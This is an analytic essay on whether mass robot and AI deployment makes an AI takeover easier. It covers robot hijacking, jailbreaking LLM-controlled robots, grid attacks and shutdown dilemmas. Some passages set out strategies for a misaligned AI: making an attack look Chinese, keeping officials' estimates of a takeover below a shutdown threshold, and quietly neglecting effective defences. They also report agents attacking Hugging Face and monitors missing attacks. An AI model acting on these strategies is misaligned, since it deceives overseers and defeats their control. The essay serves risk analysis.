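*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) examines what could happen if robots become common while AI becomes far more capable. It covers civilian robots and excludes those that an enemy state might build for war. Its most quoted claim is that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an adversary that uses AI.

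The claim applies to robots that hardly exist yet. Vermeer and colleagues have in mind machines with high mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. The onboard computing would let a hijacked robot keep planning after somebody cut its connection. A robot that can't run such a model would be less useful to the attacker, and a hacked robot vacuum cleaner could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

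The paper compares such a robot to an insider threat, a trusted employee who turns against an organisation. The owner has already let the robot into the house or the refinery, just as the owner of an AI agent has already given it accounts. The harm depends on who takes control. A lone criminal might use the robot to stalk or assault somebody without being there. An organised group might carry out a campaign of terror. In the worst cases, a state or a misaligned AGI would exploit a flaw common to many robots and coordinate attacks across a country.

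In one scenario, robots, drones and vehicles attack fuel storage at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which handle about a third of American container shipping. Driverless vehicles block the roads and autonomous trains block the railways, so emergency crews can't get in. Repairs then take longer because robots had replaced many of the people who knew how to do them. The slow repair is the part most specific to an automated society, since a port attacked by terrorists today would still have its repair crews and would recover sooner.

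Vermeer and colleagues nevertheless judge that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings, and that companies could manage much of the danger by properly applying existing security practice. They see a trade-off in the most capable machines, because the abilities that make a robot useful to its owner also make it useful to a hijacker. A robot that can cook, lift a patient and repair a boiler can do many more kinds of harm than one that only mops floors.

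The paper doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are, and most of them involve a human attacker. It is more convincing about the update channel than about the robots. Tesla has changed the software in two million cars at once, and CrowdStrike accidentally crashed 8.5 million computers. But makers were on course to ship only tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026, and the robots that already exist in the millions can't do what the scenario requires. The takeover requirement would fall most if mobile, dexterous robots became as common as cars and their makers still updated them the way they do today.

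### Robots that researchers have taken over

In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep on an American motorway while a journalist who had agreed to the test was driving. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Miller and Valasek had spent a long time studying one model, but the flaw they found was present in all the recalled vehicles.

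In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. It let an intruder take full control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby without human help, much as Mirai spread among cameras. The G1 is the most widely shipped humanoid, at about 7,000 units according to El Diario Web, so this one flaw could have exposed a sizeable share of the world's humanoids. However, the infection could travel only over short-range radio, which would have slowed its spread.

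Robots that take instructions from language models can also be manipulated into agreeing to harmful tasks that they refuse when asked directly. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) used an AI system to write requests that would get past a robot's safety training. They tested it on a driving model, a wheeled research robot and a commercial robot dog, often with a 100% success rate.

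These were small demonstrations by people who wanted the makers to fix the problems. None of them shows that an intruder could coordinate thousands of robots or make a robot dog do anything of strategic value. The language-model result also concerns outsiders tricking a robot's model, and a misaligned model wouldn't need to be tricked into misusing the robot.

### Whether hijacked appliances could bring down a grid

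The cameras in the Mirai botnet used too little electricity to disturb a power grid, but a water heater uses hundreds of times as much as a camera. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) worked out what an attacker could do to a grid by switching on many such appliances at once.

A grid has to generate as much electricity as its customers are using at every moment. If demand suddenly jumps, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. If the frequency falls too far, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse. In a simulation of a small test grid, Soltan and colleagues found that a 30% jump in demand made every generator disconnect. An attacker would need to control about 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 electric water heaters in the area to cause a jump that large.

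Power lines could fail even if the generators kept running. When one line overloads and shuts off, its current moves to other lines and may overload them too. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand started a cascade that shut off 263 lines and left 86% of the demand without power. An attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners to cause that rise, or about one for every 67 Polish households. Mirai infected nearly three times as many devices at its peak, though they were not high-power appliances. An attacker could also make electricity more expensive, since a 5% rise in peak demand could raise the cost of generating it by 20%.

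Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a large North American regional grid with more than 5,000 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect), compared with nine in the small test grid. They also modelled in detail how the grid's protective equipment would react and tried stronger attacks than the original ones. The attacks could split the grid into separate parts and force it to cut off some customers, but in a wide range of cases the protections prevented a total blackout.

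Much of that protection comes from relays that automatically disconnect some districts when the frequency drops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grid is supplying 50 gigawatts and an attacker switches on another 2.5 gigawatts of air conditioning. The relays disconnect 5% of the load, which is about 2.6 gigawatts and includes some of the hijacked air conditioners. One customer in 20 loses power, which could be deadly in a heatwave, but the frequency recovers and the grid keeps running for everyone else.

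The rebuttal assumes an attacker who knows little about the grid. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) dropped this assumption in *MaDIoT 2.0*, which considers high-power devices such as electric-car chargers. They found that an attacker who knew the state of the grid could strike when and where it was least stable, causing damage that the protections would have prevented in a cruder attack. Cardenas had also worked on the reassuring study. A misaligned AI would be more likely than the operator of a camera botnet to analyze the grid in this way.

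Inverters let an attacker change supply as well as demand, and a few makers control a lot of them. The European grid keeps enough reserve to survive the sudden loss of about 3 gigawatts. SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), an analysis by the consultancy DNV, found that more than a dozen makers each control considerably more inverter capacity than that. On a sunny afternoon, switching off 1.5% of the capacity that the European Solar Manufacturing Council attributes to Chinese-made inverters would remove about 3 gigawatts of supply. Reuters reported in 2025 that somebody in China had remotely disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, though it couldn't establish how many.

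Protective equipment doesn't always prevent a blackout. On 28 April 2025 nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after the voltage rose too high. Protection systems disconnected generators, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more generators to disconnect. The relays that cut off customers when frequency falls could not stop a failure caused by excessive voltage. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack, and engineers had restored most of the supply by the next morning.

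On balance, the 2019 study makes causing a blackout through household appliances look much harder than the 2018 study did. Inverters and chargers are more worrying because an attacker could reach a large amount of power through a handful of companies.

### Disrupting an economy and running one

A blackout wouldn't by itself give a misaligned AI control of anything, and it would threaten the AI's own data centres, which need electricity more urgently than people do. An attacker that can disrupt a society by breaking one essential system would still have to keep all of them working to run that society.

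Suppose that making computer chips depends on 200 sites, including mines, chemical plants and power stations, and that each has a 99% chance of running for a year without people. If the sites fail independently, the chance that all 200 keep running is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. An attacker could stop chip production by disabling any one of them.

Inverters, hijacked cars and hacked controllers are mostly useful for disruption. But to keep an economy going, an AI would need machines that can repair other machines, which is the work robots do worst.

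*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule without people only if it had robots that could maintain everything it depended on. If the AI built those robots itself, people would probably notice and attack before it finished, and chip factories would be the hardest part to build. The essay mentions an ordinary way round this problem, which is for the AI to take over a world that is already fully robotic, with a robot in every home. The AI wouldn't have to build the robots in secret because customers would already have bought them.

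An AI would have to meet RAND's condition of being able to keep operating without people only if it meant to kill everyone and survive. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in control while people still did important physical jobs.

But as long as an AI depends on people, they can bargain with it or stop work.

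### How long until AI could do without people

Cotra calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could go on making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. It would need to run power stations, repair buildings, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build the robots that did all this. She deliberately included deployment in the definition, so an AI able to run a power station wouldn't count if people still ran all the power stations.

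In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss why their forecasts differ so much. Cotra thinks AI might stop needing humans within five years, and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

They disagree first about what is wrong with today's humanoids. Cotra leans towards thinking the main problem is the AI that controls them, as it was with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful quite suddenly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal cuts. Robots have no equivalent, and he suspects they may need a different kind of technology to get one.

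Lee's main evidence is the slow spread of machines that already work. Six years before the discussion, he saw Starship's wheeled delivery robots bringing people lunch at a university and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they need repairs and earn little. Waymo's cars also drive themselves well, but it will still take years to build enough of them to replace most taxis. Once someone builds a humanoid with all the abilities of a person, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or a billion cheap, reliable ones.

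Cotra asked him whether, once everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough, it would be right to extrapolate the growth in production. Lee said that manufacturing growth is predictable, but that it doesn't help much if the robots keep breaking. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, about what Counterpoint expects, and double their output every year until 2036:

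| How long each robot lasts | Working robots in 2036 |
|---|---|
| More than ten years | about 102 million |
| One year | about 51 million |
| One week | about 1 million |

Yearly doubling for a decade is a generous assumption. The firm behind the 19,100 figure expects about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million by 2030, according to WAM, or growth of about 70% a year. At that rate, the number in use would not reach 100 million until around 2039, even if none broke before then.

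Lee also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that chip companies would profit from automating that work, so AI systems will probably have learned it on the job before any takeover. She adds that very capable systems might also work it out from textbooks and experiments, though badly at first.

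Companies have less financial reason to automate the last few tasks in each job. Lee expects them to use specialised robots for 95–99% of the work and pay a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a machine or repairing it, because this is cheaper than a humanoid. Those people would be spread all over the world. If an AI needs ore from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will take over the remaining tasks at about the same time, as language models did with coding, conversation and essays.

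Cotra also thinks AI might skip humanoids. Very capable systems could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines that would do the work instead. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Nobody has built such machines, so the counts of robots and factories can't settle this part of the argument.

On the robot route, Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands, the rate of humanoid production, and progress in robots that cope with changes around them. If that progress stalled, she would move her forecast to a later date. Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their cost and how easy they are to repair. He said a rapid rise in numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good.

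Both research firms counted more than three times as many robots shipped in the first half of 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. But this is weak evidence for Cotra's forecast while most of the robots go to entertainers and researchers. The Straits Times reports that carmakers, among the first industrial customers, were running trials with only single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of humanoids per plant. Neither firm published how long the robots it counted last, which is what Lee most wants to know.

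Lee and Cotra both expect an intermediate stage in which an AI makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces follow its instructions. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would take tens of millions of people. Cotra suggests that a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and wants someone to map all the jobs involved and track the total as it falls.

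A misaligned AI that depended on tens of millions of workers in many countries would have great difficulty forcing them to keep working, and a general strike would defeat it. If it needed only a few thousand, it might manage to bribe or threaten them. Each job that a robot takes over in a mine, power station or chip factory reduces the number of workers the AI would need, even if nobody associates that job with AI.

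## Why dependence on AI makes it harder to switch off

A misaligned AI could stay running without defeating the people able to stop it, if those people decide that stopping it would do too much harm. A government might be able to shut down every data centre in the country but leave them on because hospitals, banks and power companies could no longer work without them.

A simple comparison shows how dependence affects the decision. Let p be the chance that AI systems are attempting a takeover, L the loss if they succeed, s the chance that a shutdown would stop them, and C the cost of the shutdown. Switching off is worthwhile if p × s × L is greater than C, which means:

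p > C ÷ (s × L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI takeover would do 1,000 units of harm to a country. If the country uses little AI, a shutdown might do 1 unit of harm and have a 90% chance of working, so officials should order one once they think a takeover attempt is more than about 0.1% likely. If the country depends on AI, a shutdown might do 100 units of harm and have only a 50% chance of working, because the AI runs in so many places. The threshold for ordering a shutdown then rises to 20%.

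Officials who put the chance at 5% would switch the AI off in the first case but not in the second. Takeover would be easier in the dependent country because a misaligned AI would only have to keep officials' estimate below 20%, rather than hide completely.

Officials who regard a takeover as far worse than 1,000 units should act on weaker evidence. But they would also act on more false alarms, and each unnecessary shutdown would do serious harm in a country that depends on AI.

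### The steps of a shutdown

To switch off a misaligned AI, people have to detect that something is wrong, attribute it to the right cause, decide to act, cut the AI off and then run things without it. Wide deployment changes each step:

| Step | How wide deployment changes it |
|---|---|
| Detect | AI monitors can watch far more activity than people can, but they may share the blind spots or aims of the AI they watch. |
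| Attribute | AI can search records quickly, but more systems and suppliers could be to blame. |
| Decide | More people would lose something in a shutdown, so more would oppose it. |
| Cut off | A supplier can stop many customers' systems at once, but the AI may also run on computers that no supplier controls. |
| Run without | Fewer people still know how to do the work, and there may be too few of them. |

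AI companies have worked mostly on detecting harmful AI activity and cutting it off. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a procedure that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face incident. An AI monitor reads agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says it would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

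The rule is easy for OpenAI to follow because an unnecessary pause only delays its own work. A hospital would find it much harder to adopt the same rule for software that sets patients' drug doses.

Detection is still unreliable. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks. Half of them went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

Several products and proposals would make AI easier to cut off. The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop one request, one agent or a company's whole account, and blocks the logins an agent needs. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that advanced chips should run only with a valid licence. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require leading developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep.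 Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026).

A switch that can stop a single agent makes a shutdown less disruptive if people know which agent to stop. None of these measures helps a customer keep working after the AI is switched off.

### Why people might not agree to a shutdown

MIRI argues in *Takeover Not Required* that although people could physically shut AI down, this isn't a real option because they would first have to agree that the threat was real. MIRI can't think of any authority that the American left and right, Europe, Russia and China would all believe. Some credible experts would also always say that the current system was safe. If several governments had to act together, the decision would depend on the most sceptical one.

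MIRI's historical example is the tribute to Thomas Edison after he died in October 1931. In MIRI's account, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes, but critics objected to the lost production and the danger to life. In *Statement on a National Tribute to Thomas Alva Edison*, President Hoover (1931) rejected a suggestion to stop the generators as "a great peril to life", because fire protection, water supply, lifts and hospitals all needed current. He asked people to turn off their own lights for one minute instead. His statement doesn't mention a two-minute cut or lost production.

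Hoover's statement is good evidence of how dependent the country had become on electricity. But it is little help in predicting what people would do in an emergency, because the benefit of a tribute could not justify the deaths.

MIRI's other cases are unplanned power failures. By its figures, as many as 90 people died as a result of the 2003 blackout and about 700 in the Texas power failures of 2021, and both cost billions of dollars. A leader who proposed an AI shutdown that would do similar harm would be asking people to accept definite losses to avoid a danger that many of them doubted. However, a planned shutdown could leave the electricity on and spare the most essential services, so it might do much less harm than a sudden blackout.

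Removing AI also gets harder as people get used to its benefits. MIRI imagines a hospital that saves 100 lives a week, then 200 once it uses AI. If the hospital later proposes to remove the AI, this looks like letting 100 people a week die, even though saving 100 a week was once normal.

Removing the AI could lead to even more deaths if staff have forgotten how to work without it. If the hospital could now save only 60 people a week on its own, removing the AI would lead to 140 more deaths a week, 40 of them due to lost skills. The hospital could have prevented those 40 deaths by keeping its staff in practice.

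### The ground stop of November 2026

MIRI underrates how quickly people can stop something important when one organisation has the authority to. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights nationwide because radar and radio links had become unreliable. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the trouble began at about 15:30 and affected 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. Flights resumed at 20:15.

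Nobody knew the cause when the FAA stopped the flights. The Homeland Security Secretary said there was no sign of an attack. Some people suspected a new AI tool that the FAA had begun to introduce, but its maker quickly denied any connection, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Two days later, officials were still investigating whether the cause was faulty equipment or a faulty installation.

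In December, the companies and the government still disagreed about the cause. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports that the FAA's head blamed a badly configured and badly installed router in Arkansas. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*, Cisco, which makes one of the routers, said the two types could work together if the contractor integrated them properly. The other router's maker said its product had performed as the contractor had configured it.

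The FAA could restart flights without settling this dispute. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* explains that L3Harris had blocked two sites, in Arkansas and Texas, and the network had become stable. Waiting for everyone to agree on the cause would have kept aircraft on the ground for more than two weeks.

A quick restart would be riskier if a misaligned AI had caused the problem. The AI could behave normally once people blocked the sites they suspected, and officials under pressure to reopen the airports would have little reason to keep investigating. An AI shutdown would also be harder than the ground stop was, because many hospital patients can't wait for treatment the way passengers can wait for a flight.

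### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

A government that doesn't know who is attacking may choose a response that helps the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises that RAND began in spring 2025. Each was a two-hour discussion in which 11 to 14 participants played senior US national security officials and advised the president. Of the 50 participants in all, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

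Each exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hit driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second turn was set a week later, after investigators had confirmed that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents. The agents were spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

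The participants' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

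The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for China's help. A misaligned AI might therefore gain a lot from making its attack look Chinese, even if the attack itself was obvious.

Participants also identified measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have entered and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But they doubted that the government could shut down selected machines. It would need to know which ones were in use and which were vulnerable, and then get their makers, including companies abroad, to cooperate. When participants wanted a list of what to unplug, they had to start from the government's general list of critical sectors.

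They found many other things missing:

- experts and tools that could quickly analyse an AI, trace its origin and tell an accident from an attack;
- communications that a rogue AI could not compromise;
- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care;
- a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI;
- a way to counterattack against the AI;
- plans for targeted shutdowns, international cooperation and messages to the public.

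Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some participants thought the scale of the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

In every exercise, some participants also argued that the country would need AI to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks. That makes a general shutdown harder to choose, since it would remove the defenders' AI along with the attacker's.

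These were short discussions among people RAND had invited, so they are weak evidence of what a real government would do. They were also easier than a real crisis in one respect, because the second turn told participants who the attacker was, which real officials might still be arguing about a week later.

### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

Later that year, Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. All three options he considered have serious drawbacks:

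| Option | Damage to people | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses damage electronics | Widespread damage to power grids and communications, and a risk of nuclear retaliation | Buildings could protect the computers inside them |
| A global internet shutdown | Disruption of finance, public safety, industrial controls and military operations | The internet has many alternative routes, and the AI would survive on the computers it already occupied |
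| Specialised AI that competes with the rogue AI or deletes it | Possible loss of control over the new AI as well | The rogue AI might defeat it |

**Electromagnetic pulses** would be strong only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear explosions. A metal-clad building without windows would cut the field inside to about a tenth of its strength outside, so a data centre's computers might survive while the grid around it failed. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war.

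**An internet shutdown** would need the cooperation of many companies and governments. One method would be to turn off the main directory servers that help computers find websites by name. Twelve organisations run them, nine of which are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would probably keep working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names. Physically disconnecting the more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables would be impossible in the time available. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

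**Specialised AI** might compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or hunt it down and delete it. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. Restrictions that kept a hunting AI under human control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue AI.

Any of these options makes sense only if it harms the AI more than it harms people's ability to fight back. A long power cut might meet that condition today, since AI needs electricity and people can survive for a while without it. The condition would become harder to meet if people came to rely on AI for food, water and medical care while the AI acquired its own protected computers and robots.

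Vermeer deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a group of data centres, which he says would probably be better where people can identify specific targets. His results are therefore a reason to act early, while the AI is still in a few known places. FirstEnergy could have contained the 2003 blackout by cutting off some customers early. But acting early means accepting a sure loss while the evidence is still weak.

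### What the pauses of 2026 show

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training runs, tool use or evaluations within days or weeks of incidents involving their agents. They did this while competing with each other, which is evidence that competition doesn't make stopping impossible.

The companies were in a good position to pause training. Each could decide for itself, controlled the computers involved and bore most of the cost. No patient or bank customer depends on a model that is still in training. A pause is also easier to accept because the company can choose when to end it.

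Even so, after OpenAI realised that its agents might have attacked Hugging Face, it needed nine days to shut down every version of the research models involved.

Withdrawing AI from an economy would involve thousands of organisations that didn't build the models and may not know everywhere they use them. A developer could cut off all its customers at once, but it couldn't give a hospital more nurses or teach a bank's staff to check payments by hand. Each organisation would also be tempted to wait for others to stop first, because if only one bank stopped using AI, it would lose business and the rest of the system would still be exposed.

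Some work can also be paused for longer than other work. A training run can stop for two weeks and continue where it left off. A bank might hold some payments for a day. A grid operator can't pause at all, so it could switch off its AI only if trained staff or simpler software took over immediately.

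## Whether wider deployment raises or lowers the requirement

In each of RAND's exercises, some participants wanted to keep AI running because the country would need it to fight back. Wide deployment gives a misaligned AI more equipment to seize, but it also gives people more to resist with. If the second effect is larger, deployment raises the takeover requirement.

### The defenders' case

AI can help defenders before, during and after an attack by searching software for flaws that people can then repair, watching every login at once, and working out what an intruder changed. It also makes expertise cheaper, so a small waterworks that could never afford a security team might be able to afford AI that does part of the job.

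Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made an ambitious version of this case in a July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*. In that scenario's worse ending, misaligned AIs gain the trust of corporate and political leaders and then kill most or all of humanity with a biological weapon. Kokotajlo (2025) answers Buterin's points one by one in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Abram Demski, one of the other researchers in the discussion, explains that Buterin accepts the story up to its final step for the sake of argument. Buterin then concludes that none of the AI's weapons (biotechnology, hacking and persuasion) is sure to work.

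Buterin's main reason is that fast progress would help defenders too. He argues that if the world's strongest AI could turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then to help stop an epidemic. He also wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could take over a central system for finding threats and use it to attack.

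Results from 2025 and 2026 only partly support the general case. Security software protected the larger Polish heating plant, and one of OpenAI's AI monitors flagged a misbehaving agent within minutes. But staff took hours to stop that agent, and Anthropic's monitoring repeatedly missed half of a set of simulated attacks.

AI models have also become good at exploiting flaws, and defenders can use this skill to decide which flaws to repair first. Between them, they have solved most of the tasks in ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face incident. But attackers can use the same skill, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offence in unpredictable ways.

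Flaws also take longer to repair than to find. Bono (2026) points out in *The Adversarial Discount*, a mathematical model of AI in cybersecurity, that attackers can adapt immediately, while defenders have to turn each discovery into a change that doesn't break anything, possibly on many systems that can't stop running. A power company could discover a flaw in its controllers in an afternoon and still be replacing them ten years later.

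### Who would build the defences

Demski objects that in *AI 2027*, the defensive technology would come from the AIs it was supposed to stop. All the best AIs belong to one coalition, so if an invention would block their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

Kokotajlo thinks AIs could neglect effective defences without arousing suspicion. He compares them to OpenAI, which could put much more effort into rules that would stop it from gaining too much power. Few people find it sinister that the company doesn't, because they disagree about what it should be doing. Similarly, an AI could fund many impressive defence projects and neglect only the ones that would work.

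Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, suggests a test in which the developer's staff ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the developer could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson doubts that a company would go to this much trouble. Kokotajlo concedes that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he was imagining leaders who trusted it and only a few suspicious employees.

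People would be safer if a rival AI were aligned. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly rival could foil any particular plan, such as a biological attack, if it prepared carefully, but he worries that it would be too far behind. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too much to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader and at least one of them had an aligned AI, but he expects that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson replies that a six-month delay seems fine, because a takeover and the physical defences against it would both take years to prepare.

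Buterin told 80,000 Hours that when every AI grows exponentially, their relative strengths stay the same, but when growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose one AI starts 10% ahead of another, and each AI's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability. By the time the second AI is five times as capable as when it started, the first is 83% ahead. Buterin's argument about the second-strongest AI is therefore much weaker if AI systems rapidly improve themselves.

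Having several AIs doesn't help if they are all misaligned. Lukas Finnveden expects they would cooperate to overthrow humanity and share the gains. Another commenter thinks one of them might instead side with people in return for a larger share, but people would have no way to enforce the bargain afterwards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubts that defences would arrive in time even without sabotage. He asks why nobody built an AI to talk people out of AI-encouraged delusions before such delusions became a problem. One case doesn't prove much, but it shows that people may not build a defence even when they can.

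### Defensive AI as a target

An AI monitor that can only read records can raise an alarm but can't stop an intruder. To respond within seconds, the monitor needs the power to close accounts, disconnect machines and install repairs. Anyone who redirected it could use the same powers to lock out the staff. CrowdStrike's software had similarly deep access, which is why one bad update did so much damage.

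An attacker might only need to alter the information a defensive AI relies on, rather than break into the AI itself. *SoK* describes a hypothetical electricity company whose AI assistant helps staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and decide what to do. The assistant looks things up in manuals, old incident reports and notices from suppliers. An attacker alters one of these sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching operation that looks correct but is unsafe. A tired operator accepts it. Other software then reuses the same false information, which puts stress on neighbouring systems and delays the repair.

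A misaligned defensive AI would be worse still, because it would already be inside the systems it defends. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked research on "AI self-attacks", in which an AI attacks the computers that host it, fifth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Gekker and colleagues also say that organisations are adopting AI faster than they are learning to secure it, and that the gap is widening.

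To avoid this risk, defenders can give their AI fewer powers, but they then lose some of the speed that made it worth having. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much of their AI an attacker could turn against them.

### Why attackers may gain first

The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how this balance changes when both sides invest more. In its models of ground invasions and of some cyberattacks, the extra investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

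Their cyberattack model is about zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Suppose the defenders' software has N flaws, the attacker finds a of them and the defenders find d. If each side's finds are random, the defenders will have missed a fraction (N − d)/N of the attacker's finds, so:

expected zero-days = a × (N − d) ÷ N

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives:

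| Flaws that each side finds | Chance that defenders missed a given flaw | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 | 0% | 0 |

While the attacker and the defenders both know little, they rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. Later, the defenders have found nearly all the flaws, and the attacker has few left to use. Invasions work similarly. In 1940 the German army went around the Maginot Line, fortifications that France had built along only part of its eastern border, partly to save money. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France might well have been easier to defend if both countries had spent twice as much.

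The zero-day model makes three assumptions:

- The two sides' finds are unrelated.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the period.
- Finds increase in proportion to effort until none are left.

Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If the two sides tend to find the same flaws, the defenders do better because they have already repaired much of what the attacker finds. Their findings could overlap in this way if both use similar AI tools.

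The second assumption is the most doubtful for a society still deploying AI, because every new system adds code. Defenders win decisively only if they find most flaws faster than new ones appear. AI could help them by writing safer code, but Gekker and colleagues warn that AI-written code can also spread vulnerable software at scale.

In the model, a flaw is also harmless once the defenders have found it, but a known weakness can stay open for years, as factory passwords did. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the result matters in practice only if companies invest in defence. Leading companies are willing to spend heavily on it, but organisations that lag behind may stay in the part of the table where attackers gain.

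Some kinds of defence may never catch up with attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern appears if defenders can eventually cover every route of attack, and if covering a route is enough to block it. They doubt that the pattern holds for missiles. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting its target, about two missiles get through when ten interceptors are fired at ten missiles, and about 20 get through when 100 are fired at 100. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. This is a reason to be less confident than Buterin about sensors and filters.

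In Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis, the attacker and defenders have separate resources, so the attacker can't gain anything by taking over the defenders' tools. A misaligned AI that redirects deployed agents takes over those tools, which strengthens it and weakens the defenders at the same time.

### A simple model of the net effect

A toy model, which doesn't come from the literature and uses invented numbers, can show how redirection changes the result. It has five quantities:

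- A is the amount of AI that people have deployed. (Earlier, A stood for the attacker's capability, which is c here.)
- s is the share of it that the misaligned AI can redirect.
- g is the fraction of the remaining AI that people can use for defence.
- D is the strength of the defences they had already.
- L is the misaligned AI's own labour.

The misaligned AI can use its own labour and whatever it redirects, a total of L + sA. Let c be its capability, measured as the amount of defence that each unit of this labour can overcome. The attack then has a strength of c(L + sA), and the defence has a strength of D + g(1 − s)A. The takeover requirement, c*, is the capability at which the two are equal:

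c* = (D + g(1 − s)A) ÷ (L + sA)

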